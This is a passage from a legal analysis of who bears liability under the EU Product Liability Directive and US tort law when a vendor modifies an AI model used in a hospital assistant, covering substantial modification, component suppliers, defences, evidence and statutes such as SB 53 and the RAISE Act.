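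The patient can claim for physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that she doesn't use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* ("new product liability") that the old €500 deduction for property damage disappears. The patient can't claim under the Directive for discrimination, a breach of privacy or a purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) illustrates the exclusion of financial loss with JPMorgan Chase, which warned in October that customers who give an AI agent their bank login would bear any losses themselves. The hospital group can't claim for its own losses because the Directive doesn't compensate organisations.

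No contract or licence can reduce what an injured person recovers. The warranty disclaimers in the MIT and Apache licences may bind the vendor and the group, but they are no defence against the patient's claim.

### The start date and the national laws

The Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, and lawyers disputed whether software was a product under that law. If the original developer released its model in mid-2026 and the vendor delivered its version in 2027, the patient would probably have to sue the developer under the old law and the vendor and the group under the new one. For the next few years, developers of existing models will therefore be harder to hold liable than the firms that modify them.

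Read literally, neither directive covers a product placed on the market on 9 December itself. Austria's draft law avoids this gap by covering all products placed on the market after 8 December.

EU countries have until 9 December to put the Directive into national law. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, according to Januschewsky, and the official gazette published it on 27 October. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* ("new product liability law"), confirms that the German law takes effect on 9 December. Austria is late. Consultation on the justice ministry's draft closed on 12 November, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

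A delay matters because a directive binds countries, not companies. In a country without the new law, the patient generally couldn't enforce the Directive against a private vendor, and the court could only interpret existing national law as consistently with the Directive as possible. She might do better against a publicly owned hospital, since people can sometimes enforce a directive against public bodies.

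### Who controlled the change

A manufacturer controls a change if it makes the change itself, or authorises or consents to someone else making it. Under the Directive, it also keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply software updates, directly or through someone else.

If the vendor's change was within the original developer's control, the developer is liable for any defect the change caused. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product, but not if the defect came from software, an update or a substantial modification under its control. The vendor may also be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component. If the change was outside the developer's control, the developer can still use that defence. Whoever substantially modified the product and then supplied it or put it into service counts as a manufacturer.

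In the closed variant of the hospital example, the developer would fairly clearly be liable for damage from the unlearning, even if it never looked at the vendor's data. It gives the vendor access to change the model, serves the result from its own machines and can update it at any time, so it has authorised the change on any reading.

It's less clear in this variant that the vendor has supplied a component. A component can be any item, "tangible or intangible", so an adapter or steering software qualifies, and a set of training examples might. But a vendor that only runs a training job through the developer's interface is providing a service. A digital service counts as a component only if the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it, which is hard to argue for a training job that finished months ago.

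With an open-weight model, much depends on whether the licence counts as consent to modification. The MIT and Apache licences expressly allow anyone to modify the software, which is authorisation in the ordinary sense of the word. But if that were enough, a developer would be liable for every substantial modification a stranger made to its model, including one that removed its protections. The rule that treats modifiers as manufacturers would then almost never apply to open software.

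The recitals also suggest a narrower meaning. A manufacturer doesn't consent to someone else adding a component merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit it. This doesn't settle the matter, because the passage concerns added components rather than modifications, and a licence gives permission rather than merely failing to prohibit. A court will probably still require consent to a particular change or supplier. On that view, Google DeepMind didn't take control of Hirundo's version of Gemma by featuring it in an official showcase, which is close to recommending a brand. The answer would be different if Google presented Hirundo's version as part of its own product.

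The developer of an open-weight model can't reach the copy on the hospital's servers, but it can publish a corrected version for anyone to download. Read literally, the rule on updates might therefore put every later change within the developer's control, even one it never heard about. It makes more sense to hold the developer answerable for failing to correct its own model, and for other people's modifications only if it authorised or consented to them. The corrected weights would be of limited use to the hospital group anyway, because installing them would overwrite the vendor's unlearning.

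### How the vendor and the hospital become manufacturers

A vendor that substantially modifies a model outside the developer's control and then "makes it available on the market" becomes a manufacturer of the modified model. That phrase covers any commercial supply for use in the EU, paid or free. In the hospital example, the vendor downloads the model, changes it and delivers the result for a fee. Even a single delivery to one customer very likely counts as making the model available.

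The answer is less certain if the group gives its own copy of the model to the vendor and gets it back edited. The vendor would arguably be supplying a new model, because the recitals treat a substantially modified product as new. The vendor could compare itself to a garage, which returns a customer's car but doesn't supply one, but the recitals exempt repairers only if they don't substantially modify the product.

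The vendor has its best argument against liability if it logs in to the group's servers and edits the weights there, because it then supplies no file and the group puts the edited model into service. The group would probably count as the edited model's manufacturer, because the definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who has a product made for them.

The vendor can also become a manufacturer by putting its name on the model, even if it changed almost nothing. The Directive explicitly covers anyone who presents themselves as the manufacturer this way, although lawyers disagree about whether branding makes a company the provider of a model under the AI Act. Microsoft calls its version of R1 "MAI-DS-R1" and describes itself as the developer, so it would be a manufacturer of that model if the new law applied to its release.

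The group is also the manufacturer of the assistant as a whole, since it had the assistant developed and uses it for its own patients. Public funding doesn't exempt it. As the manufacturer, it is liable for defects in the components it integrated, including the model and the adapter. The patient can also claim against the manufacturer of a component that made the assistant defective. If the group had bought a finished assistant from a software company, that company would be the manufacturer instead, at least until somebody modified the assistant.

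The vendor may thus be liable for modifying the model, for making a component of the assistant, or both, and the two roles come with different defences.

### When a modification is substantial

If the relevant product safety law defines a substantial modification, the Directive uses that definition. Otherwise, a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the level of risk.

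The recitals point in particular to the General Product Safety Regulation, which covers consumer products. In Article 13(3) of the consolidated Regulation, the European Union (2026) treats a physical or digital change as substantial if it affects safety and meets these criteria:

- the initial risk assessment didn't foresee it;
- it changed the hazard, created a new one or increased the level of risk;
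- consumers didn't make it themselves, or have it made, for their own use.

The last criterion protects someone who has their own phone altered. It doesn't protect a vendor working for a hospital, which isn't a consumer.

Both tests depend on what the original developer foresaw. A court shouldn't treat a general warning that modifications can go wrong as foreseeing a particular one, because the warning doesn't assess that modification. DeepSeek, for example, warned that further fine-tuning could compromise R1's protections. If that warning were enough, a vendor that damaged the protections could claim that its modification wasn't substantial because DeepSeek had foreseen it. DeepSeek could then show that the damage came after release, and neither would pay for the harm.

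Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act's definition of a substantial modification should instead apply under the Directive, because the AI Act is the more specific law. The General Product Safety Regulation also may not cover software that isn't built into a physical product, although the European Commission believes it does. Hacker and Holweg conclude that the AI Act and the Directive match one to one, so a new provider under the Act is also a new manufacturer under the Directive if the Directive's other conditions are met.

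That would be convenient for companies, which would have to determine their status only once. It works reasonably well for high-risk systems because Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification of a system. But that definition compares the change with an initial conformity assessment, which a general-purpose model doesn't have.

The Commission's test and the Directive's own test can give different results. The hospital's vendor used about 1/100,000 of the computation that the Commission's test requires, so the Commission wouldn't treat it as a provider. But its edit increased harmful answers from 12 to 31 in 4,000. Because the edit changed the model's performance in a way nobody had foreseen and raised the level of risk, the vendor would be a manufacturer under the Directive's own test. Conversely, a company that trains a model on trillions of tokens in new languages may become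 a provider, but if the model is no more dangerous afterwards, the modification isn't substantial under the Directive's own test.

Hacker and Holweg align the two laws by using their own test for provider status, which is based on risk as well as computation. They also acknowledge that a company outside the Act's provider rules may still be a manufacturer under the Directive. It is safer for a vendor to assume this, because a court deciding whether to compensate an injured patient has little reason to consider how much computation the vendor used.

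Their summary of different techniques is also too simple for deciding liability. They classify reinforcement learning from human feedback as a substantial modification under both laws, and minor fine-tuning as generally insubstantial unless it brings a major risk. The hospital's vendor could use either technique to teach a model to respond to suicidal patients. If both versions missed the same proportion of veiled messages, it would be strange to hold the vendor liable for only one.

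Neither the Directive nor Article 13(3) sets a minimum increase in risk. An edit that adds one harmful answer in a million increases the level of risk, even though a test of ordinary size could not detect the increase. It is a separate question whether an edit that lowers the overall risk can still be substantial because it raises one particular risk. Other product laws are also relevant to that question.

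### The modifier's defence when every weight has changed

A modifier is not liable if it proves that the defect relates to "a part of the product not affected by the modification". The EU's lawmakers evidently had physical goods in mind. Someone who replaces the battery in a used phone shouldn't have to pay when the screen, which they never touched, causes an injury.

The Directive doesn't define "part". If it means a physical piece of the product, a vendor that fine-tunes all the weights can't claim that any part of the model was unaffected. It could still use the defence for faults in the chat window or the link to patient records. If "part" means a function, the vendor could argue that its training on biology didn't affect the model's advice on drug doses.

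The functional reading is fairer, but the vendor would have difficulty proving that the function didn't change. Suppose the original model gives 80 wrong doses in 4,000 answers and the modified model gives 82 in another 4,000. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 fewer errors per 1,000 to about 7 more, so the modification could have increased the error rate by a third without the test revealing it. The experiments in which training on insecure code led to dangerous medical advice give a court another reason to doubt that any function is sure to be unaffected by a modification.

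Evidence about the actual conversation would be more persuasive. If the original model gives the patient the same wrong dose in 96 of 100 attempts and the modified model does so in 95, the vendor has a good case that the fault came from the original model, not from its work.

The General Product Safety Regulation gives limited help with the meaning of "part". It makes anyone who substantially modifies a product responsible for the part affected, or for the whole product if the modification affects the product's safety. But a modification is substantial only if it affects safety, so on a literal reading the modifier is always responsible for the whole product. The EU's guidelines on the Regulation avoid this result by limiting responsibility to the modified part if the modifier demonstrates that the change doesn't affect the product as a whole. These rules concern duties to regulators, but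 a court interpreting "part" may well consult them.

A vendor is in a better position if its changes are in a separate adapter. The original weights stay frozen, so it is clear which part the vendor didn't alter. The vendor can also switch the adapter off and repeat the conversation. If the fault remains, the adapter didn't cause it. The two parts are not fully separate, even when stored in different files, because their outputs mix whenever the model runs, but the test still gives a clear answer in many cases.

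The hospital's vendor has only half of this advantage, because it did the unlearning in the weights themselves. To separate the effects of the unlearning from those of the adapter, it has to test the original model, the unlearned model, and the unlearned model with the adapter.

If a vendor merges its adapter into the model's weights, the model behaves the same, apart from rounding differences, but the adapter is no longer a separate part. The best argument for the functional reading is that it would be odd for liability to an injured patient to depend on how the vendor saved its work. Until a court adopts that reading, vendors have a good reason to keep their changes separate.

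### Defences for component makers and for unknown risks

Unlike a modifier, the maker of a component isn't liable if the defect comes from the design of the larger product or from instructions that the product's manufacturer gave it. Suppose the group told the vendor to train the adapter on the hospital's script for distressed patients, and the script didn't include a question about whether the patient was in danger. As the maker of the adapter, the vendor could argue that the defect came from the group's instructions. It wouldn't have that defence if it had trained the same behaviour into the weights and counted as a modifier.

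Any manufacturer can defend itself by arguing that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge accessible, not by what the company knew. Researchers have been publishing on the wide side effects of narrow fine-tuning since 2025, so a vendor that tested only the behaviour it changed would struggle to argue that such a side effect was undiscoverable. EU countries may keep existing laws that exclude this defence, or exclude it for specific categories of product.

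A defendant might also blame the patient, since a court may reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault. That argument would be unattractive when a suicidal patient harms herself after the assistant misses the danger, because the assistant was meant to recognise that danger. A third party's misconduct doesn't reduce compensation, so if the assistant is defective because its refusals are easy to get round, the group can't pay an injured person less because someone else exploited the weakness.

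### Proving the case

A patient is unlikely to have even one of the three versions of the model. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. This can include new documents compiled from existing records. It's unclear whether a court could make a vendor run new tests, which is another reason to run them before delivery.

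The Directive then helps her with several presumptions, all of which the defendant may rebut. The court presumes that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury;
- the injury came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use.

Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a hospital that let patients use a substantially modified assistant without a new assessment could easily face the presumption that a product is defective if it breaks safety rules. If the product was defective and the injury is of a kind the defect typically causes, the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury.

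Another presumption, the most important one for AI, applies when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove the defect or the causal link. She then only has to show that the defect or link is likely, without explaining how the model works. In the example where harmful answers rose from 12 to 31, about 61% of the modified model's harmful answers wouldn't have occurred without the modification. If nothing else distinguishes her conversation from the others, that figure would be enough for a court that understands "likely" as more probable than not, but it would be below the high degree of probability that national laws often require.

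The patient still has to show something under this rule, and the recitals describe it as a way to avoid reversing the burden of proof, so Hacker and Holweg go too far when they call it a far-reaching reversal. She also gets no presumption about who the manufacturer is, so if the vendor denies that it substantially modified the model, she probably has to prove that it did, using the vendor's own test results.

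When several companies are liable for the same injury, an injured person can recover the full amount from any of them, and the companies can then settle their shares among themselves. She has three years to sue once she knows, or should know, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible. Her claim also expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury is slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period. If the developer released a model in 2027, the vendor substantially modified it in 2030 and a patient was hurt in 2038, her claim against the developer would have expired in 2037, but the ten-year limit for the vendor would run until 2040.

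### The three faults

The table applies these rules to the open-weight hospital example, on the assumption that the licence doesn't count as consent and that the new law covers everyone.

| Fault | Original developer | Vendor | Hospital group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inherited: the assistant misses a veiled mention of suicide | Liable if the model was already defective for foreseeable uses | Possibly liable, as the maker of an adapter that failed in its purpose | Liable for the assistant |
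| Introduced: it gives wrong advice on isolating a patient | Not liable, because the defect arose later | Liable for substantially modifying the model | Liable for the assistant |
| Returning: hazardous biology reappears after the hospital's fine-tuning | Possibly liable, because the knowledge came from its training | Usually not liable, unless the fix was already defective at delivery | Liable for the assistant and its own change |

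The introduced fault is the simplest case. The group can't avoid liability by showing that the vendor caused it, because the group is responsible for the components it chose. The vendor can't use the modifier's defence, because the unlearning affected this advice. Once the unlearning makes the vendor a manufacturer, it is a manufacturer of the whole modified model, so a patient who received a wrong drug dose could sue the vendor too. The vendor would then have to prove that its work hadn't affected the part of the model that gave the dose.

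For the inherited fault, the vendor's liability may depend on whether it modifies the model itself or supplies a separate adapter. Suppose the vendor barely improves the responses to suicidal patients and makes nothing worse. Because the risk hasn't risen, the vendor hasn't substantially modified the model, and the recitals exempt operations that don't amount to substantial modification. But a separate adapter is arguably a product itself, and its purpose is to prevent harm. If it fails to do so, it may be defective in the same way as a smoke alarm that doesn't sound. The vendor could reply that the assistant was just as unsafe without the adapter, so the adapter didn't make it defective. The patient seems to have the better argument if the group would not have released the assistant without the adapter, but the wording is compatible with both arguments.

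The original developer's liability for an inherited fault depends on what the public can expect of a general-purpose model. Ruling out medical use in the documentation helps the developer's case, because the court must consider a product's presentation and intended purpose. It doesn't fully protect the developer, because the court must also consider uses the developer could reasonably foresee.

When a fault returns after the hospital's own fine-tuning, the vendor can normally show that the defect arose after delivery. The patient's best reply would be that customers routinely fine-tune their models, so a fix that disappears the first time they do was never safe for foreseeable use. The vendor may also be liable for not supplying an update needed to keep the product safe, if it can still update the part that failed. But the hospital's plan lets the vendor retrain only the adapter, so the vendor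 could fairly argue that it had no control over the weights where the biology knowledge returned.

### Free and open-source models

The Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a volunteer project released the original model, the patient couldn't claim against the project, but she could still claim against the group, which built the model into its assistant. The vendor isn't exempt, because it charges for its work.

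Most capable open-weight models come from companies, and it is doubtful that the exemption covers them. Publishing software in an open repository isn't commercial by itself, but it can be part of a commercial activity. Januschewsky, a small software developer, would not expect the exemption to cover a free tool that a business offers on its own website, though he isn't certain. A company that gives away weights and sells access to the same model is in a similar position. That company could still qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption, so it might be exempt from some documentation duties but still liable for injuries.

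### Harms left to national law

National law covers the losses that the Directive leaves out, such as those from discrimination and defamation, and lets a patient sue for negligence alongside a product claim. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in the 2013 *Autocomplete* case that Google could be liable for defamatory search suggestions once it knew about them. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to apply the same principle to companies that fine-tune language models. A vendor that learns its modified model is producing false accusations about a real person should therefore act, even if its contract has ended.

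Some national laws also allow claims for breaking a statute that protects individuals. Hacker and Holweg believe the AI Act clearly qualifies. That is plausible for its rules on the accuracy of high-risk systems, but much less so for a duty to keep technical documentation for a regulator.

In most national negligence claims, the injured person has to prove fault without the Directive's presumptions. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, partly to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member of the European Parliament. One gap they discuss is the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to a system.

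The Parliament debated the subject again on 22 October 2026 and split, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the proposal back. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right who led the Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, replied that the AI Act is already a full set of rules. But the Act doesn't determine who compensates a patient. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a new liability law that would also cover the testing and development of AI. The 2024 Directive applies only once a product is on the market or in service, so it wouldn't cover someone hurt while a vendor was still testing its changes.

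## Who pays for harm under United States law

The United States has no general statute like the EU's Product Liability Directive. A patient hurt by the hospital group's assistant would rely mainly on state common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, so who pays can vary by state. Her safest claim is for negligence. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* describes negligence as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Strict product liability is available only if the court treats the model or the assistant as a product. An established rule about protective services can also let an injured stranger sue the vendor, whether or not it supplied a product.

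### Whether a model is a product

Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, writes that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. The best-known chatbot ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. She sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. In May 2025 the court refused to dismiss most of her claims. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so it decided only that the case could continue.

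The court treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia's complaints about the design were that the app didn't check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech, but the court said it wasn't prepared to accept that yet.

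Oddly, this distinction would treat the assistant's two failures in the hospital case differently. A patient whose veiled mention of suicide went unnoticed can argue that the assistant was badly designed because it could not reliably detect danger and alert a nurse. Wrong advice about isolating an infectious patient looks more like bad information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a strict liability claim by two people who were poisoned after relying on a book about mushrooms, because the ideas in a book are not a product. Someone harmed by the isolation advice should therefore base the claim on the unlearning that damaged the model rather than on the advice itself.

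*Garcia* never reached a jury because the defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle it along with several similar suits. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings. The court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No appeals court reviewed the ruling, and a trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts.

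Several later cases could settle the question but haven't. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped several suits against OpenAI under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). There are twelve suits, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Despite the title, grouping the suits doesn't decide whether ChatGPT is a product. In April a federal judge let a family go ahead with another suit against OpenAI, over a man who killed his mother and himself. But the dispute was about whether the family could sue in two courts at once, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

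Google and OpenAI dispute that product liability law covers chatbots. Google argued in a May motion that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable targets for product liability, as Mealey's reported in *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). OpenAI has told a Florida federal court that ChatGPT can't be considered a product.

A California verdict from March 2026 suggests that companies may gain less than they hope from arguing that their software is not a product. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that addicted young users, although the court had declined to extend product liability to social media, as SCOCAblog explains in *The platform is the product*. A patient whose product liability claim fails can still win her case, but she has to prove negligence.

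### Suppliers of a component part

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, summarises the common law in volumes called Restatements. Courts often adopt them but don't have to. Under section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a business that sells or distributes a component is liable for harm caused by the finished product in either of these situations:

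- the component was itself defective, and that defect caused the harm;
- the supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

The court in *Garcia* applied this rule to Google. Character.AI's founders had worked on language models at Google before starting the company. The court said Google would not have supplied a component if the founders had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips and cloud services. The court found these allegations sufficient to claim both that Google supplied a component and that it participated substantially. Google denies that it created, designed or managed the app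 "or any component part of it", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

The ruling is least convincing on cloud services, because renting computers to a company is not obviously a way of helping to design its product. A court that had heard the evidence might have been stricter. The ruling contrasts Google with the defendant in *Bearint v. Johnson Controls* (2006), which had designed car seats jointly with the carmaker Saturn. The *Bearint* court found no substantial participation, since most components are designed to work in a finished product.

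The developer of the hospital group's open-weight model is in a different position from Google. The group runs the developer's actual weights, so they are a component in the ordinary sense. But the developer took no part in designing the assistant, so it should be liable only if the weights themselves were defective. There is also some doubt about whether giving weights away counts as distributing a product. Ramakrishnan expects product liability not to cover many open-source releases because they involve no commercial sale or distribution. A closed-model developer that hosts the modified version and gives the vendor special access is much closer to Google's alleged role.

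Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, is more confident that these claims will succeed. Courts have extended strict liability to component makers partly because such a maker may be the only company the injured person can reach, or the one best placed to make the product safe. Sharkey concludes that developers who disclaim responsibility for what others build on their models may still be liable for a defective component.

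The vendor's liability depends largely on how it did the work. The official comments on section 5 say that a supplier doesn't substantially participate by building a part to the buyer's specifications, or merely by giving technical advice. A vendor that trained the adapter on the hospital's own script and handed it over could rely on this, but one that chose the examples, set the adapter's strength and adjusted the hospital's system prompt to suit it probably couldn't. It might then be liable for a bad combination of parts that aren't defective on their own. Suppose the adapter trains the model to ask about immediate danger at the end of a supportive reply, but the system prompt limits replies to 50 words, so the question never appears.

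Even under strict liability, the patient must prove more than that the model caused harm. As Sharkey explains, most American courts judge a product's design by weighing its risks against its benefits, and some require the injured person to identify a reasonable alternative design. The vendor's work could be evidence of such a design in a case against the original developer. If about 12 chip-hours of training cut missed mentions of suicide from 3% to 1%, a safer design evidently took little computing. The developer would answer that it made a general model, and that a change that suits a hospital might make the model worse for novelists.

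### When someone alters the product later

A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that somebody else changed the product after it was sold. The leading New York case is *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980). A factory cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine to make strings of beads, and a 17-year-old worker's hand was crushed when he reached through the hole. New York's highest court held that a manufacturer is not liable, in strict liability or negligence, if a later modification substantially alters the product and is the proximate cause of the injury (a cause close enough for the law to count). The court said a manufacturer is not responsible for changes that destroy a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been".

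The same court limited this defence in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998). Another 17-year-old lost his hand in a meat grinder after someone at the shop had removed its guard. Hobart, the manufacturer, knew that many customers removed the guards. The court held that a manufacturer may have to warn about a foreseeable alteration even if it isn't liable for the design. A warning usually costs little, and the manufacturer is well placed to learn how customers change its products. The jury put 5% of the responsibility on Hobart and 95% on the shop, before reducing the award for the worker's own share of the fault.

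New York makes another exception for a product that its manufacturer purposely designed to work without a safety feature. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the product was a forklift with a removable overhead guard. An open-weight model is arguably designed this way too, since the developer publishes the weights, knows how easily others can train away the refusals, and permits modification in the licence. Many other states use the simpler test of whether the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen the alteration. Under that test, most common changes give a developer of open weights only a weak defence, because companies fine-tune such models every day.

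Sharkey would take the duty to warn further. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), workers developed illnesses from asbestos that others had added to a manufacturer's turbines, and the US Supreme Court held that the manufacturer could have a duty to warn them. Sharkey infers that the maker of an image generator might have to warn or build in safeguards once it learns that users are fine-tuning it on child sexual abuse material. But the decision concerns maritime law and expressly rejects a duty based on foreseeability alone. It also covers only products that require the dangerous part in order to work, and the hospital's model works without the vendor's adapter.

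A court might also reject the alteration defence if the change didn't cause the injury, as when both the original model and the vendor's version miss a patient's message. The developer therefore needs a comparison with the original to show that the fault is new. Even then, the developer's duty to warn depends on what the vendor already knew. Many courts don't require a warning about a danger that an expert customer would recognise, and a firm that sells unlearning would be expected to know that unlearning has side effects.

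### Careless performance of a protective service

Section 324A of an older volume, the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, fits a safety vendor closely. It applies to anyone who undertakes a service for someone else, paid or unpaid, and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect a third person. If the provider is careless and the third person suffers physical harm as a result, the provider is liable if at least one of these is true:

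- its carelessness increased the risk of the harm;
- it had undertaken to perform a duty that its customer owed to the third person;
- the harm happened because the customer or the third person relied on the service.

The rule applies even if the patient has no contract with the vendor, and whether or not a model is a product. It therefore covers a vendor that logs in to the hospital's servers and edits the weights there, even though a court could easily treat that work as a pure service. It covers steering for the same reason.

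Florida's Supreme Court applied section 324A in *Clay Electric Cooperative v. Johnson* (2003). Jacksonville's public utility had hired a power company to maintain streetlights. One of the lights was out when a truck killed a 14-year-old boy who was walking to his school bus before dawn. The court held that the company owed the boy a duty of care, which let his family's claim proceed. The vendor's relationship with the hospital's patients is much the same, since an institution pays the vendor to maintain something that protects people the vendor will never meet.

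California's Supreme Court was less receptive in *Paz v. State of California* (2000). A motorcyclist was hurt at a junction where developers had agreed to install traffic signals but hadn't finished. The court found no duty, partly because the delay had left the junction no more dangerous than before. A vendor that fails to improve the model could make the same argument. The cases are hard to reconcile completely, since a road with a broken streetlight is no darker than one that never had a light. Reliance is probably the best way to distinguish them, because people come to depend on a working streetlight but not on a signal that hasn't been installed.

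If that is right, the vendor could be liable from the time it tells the hospital group that the work is finished. Suppose the group had a nurse reading all distressed messages overnight and reassigned her after the vendor reported that the adapter worked. If the adapted model was no better than the original, the patient is worse off because the hospital group relied on the vendor. Had the nurse stayed, the vendor's failure would have left the patient about as safe as before.

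Section 324A doesn't cover purely financial losses or distress without physical harm. The patient must also prove that the vendor was careless, so a careful vendor isn't liable under this section if its method unexpectedly fails.

### Proving each fault

The table sets out what an injured person would have to prove in the open-weight case, beyond the injury itself.

| Fault | Against the original developer | Against the vendor | Against the hospital group |
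| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inherited: the assistant misses a veiled mention of suicide | The weights were defective in themselves, or the developer was careless, and this caused the harm | The adapter was defective and caused the harm; or the vendor was careless and the hospital relied on its work or had handed over its own duty | The group used the assistant without reasonable testing or supervision, and this caused the harm |
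| Introduced: it gives wrong advice on isolating a patient | The developer failed to give a warning that the vendor needed and would have followed | The unlearning made the model defective, or careless work raised the risk, and this caused the advice | The group should have found the error before staff used the assistant, or the nurse should have noticed it |
| Returning: hazardous biology reappears after the hospital's fine-tuning | The developer was careless in releasing the knowledge, and someone's misuse of it was foreseeable | The vendor failed to warn that further training could undo its work, and the group would have acted on a warning | The group fine-tuned the model without repeating the hazard test, and this contributed to the harm |

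The hospital group is in a better position under American law than under EU law, where it would be strictly liable as the assistant's manufacturer. Most American courts regard a hospital as a provider of services, even when it uses a product to treat someone. In *Hector v. Cedars-Sinai Medical Center* (1986), for example, a California appeals court refused to hold a hospital strictly liable for a defective pacemaker. The patient would have to prove that the group was negligent, which may not be difficult if the group ran the assistant overnight with nobody on call.

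The inherited fault also raises a question of duty, because a defendant is usually not liable for another person's suicide unless the defendant had a duty to prevent it. The Florida court in *Garcia* noted that a hospital takes on such a duty towards a patient in its custody, because it can supervise and restrain her. The court found no comparable custody over an app's users, but it accepted a more general duty because the defendants had released something that created a foreseeable risk and could control that risk. A patient on a ward therefore has a stronger claim against the group than one who uses the assistant from home. A developer of open weights could argue that it lost control of the risk when the hospital downloaded the file.

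The nurse may be the most likely claimant for the introduced fault. The injured workers in *Robinson* and *Liriano* both sued the manufacturer, and such cases are common partly because workers' compensation laws usually prevent employees from suing their own employer for negligence. A nurse who follows the assistant's advice and catches the infection would have the same reason to sue the vendor.

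The nurse would have to show that the modification probably caused the advice. When the evidence is statistical, American courts often ask whether the defendant's conduct more than doubled the risk. If harmful answers rose from 12 to 31, as in the earlier test, the ratio is 2.6, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 5.0, so the vendor's expert could fairly tell the jury that the test had not established a doubling. Running the nurse's question on both versions of the model would give either side better evidence.

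A claim over the returning fault is the hardest to win. The injured person would probably be a stranger made ill by someone who used the assistant to work on a pathogen, and every defendant would blame the criminal. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI is making a similar argument about the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, saying that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information. The defendants could add that anyone can still download the unmodified model, so the criminal didn't need the hospital's version.

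The claim against the vendor would resemble *Liriano*. The hospital's staff altered the model after delivery, but the vendor knew or should have known that customers fine-tune models and that this can restore removed knowledge. A one-sentence warning in the delivery notes would probably satisfy the vendor's duty to warn. Without that warning, the injured person would still have to show that the group would have repeated the hazard test if the vendor had told it to.

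States also differ on who pays when several companies are at fault. In some, liability is joint and several, as in the EU. In others, a company that was 5% responsible pays only 5% of the damages, and if a bankrupt vendor owes the rest, the patient bears that loss.

### Statutes and bills that name modifiers

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. The law clearly covers a safety vendor, since the vendor modifies the model, but it doesn't make anyone liable. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and point to the fault of others. A vendor could argue, for example, that the original model gave the same answer.

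California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the largest models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including any fine-tuning or other material modifications the developer applies to an earlier model. The definition refers to the computing power that "the person" has used or intends to use, which suggests that a modifier's total excludes the original training, although the provision could be read to include it. The hospital's vendor used 2.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about one five-millionth of the threshold, and even the original developer used only a sixteenth of it.

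New York amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's definitions closely, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither the RAISE Act nor California's law lets an injured person sue for a violation, though a patient might cite either law as evidence of what a careful developer does.

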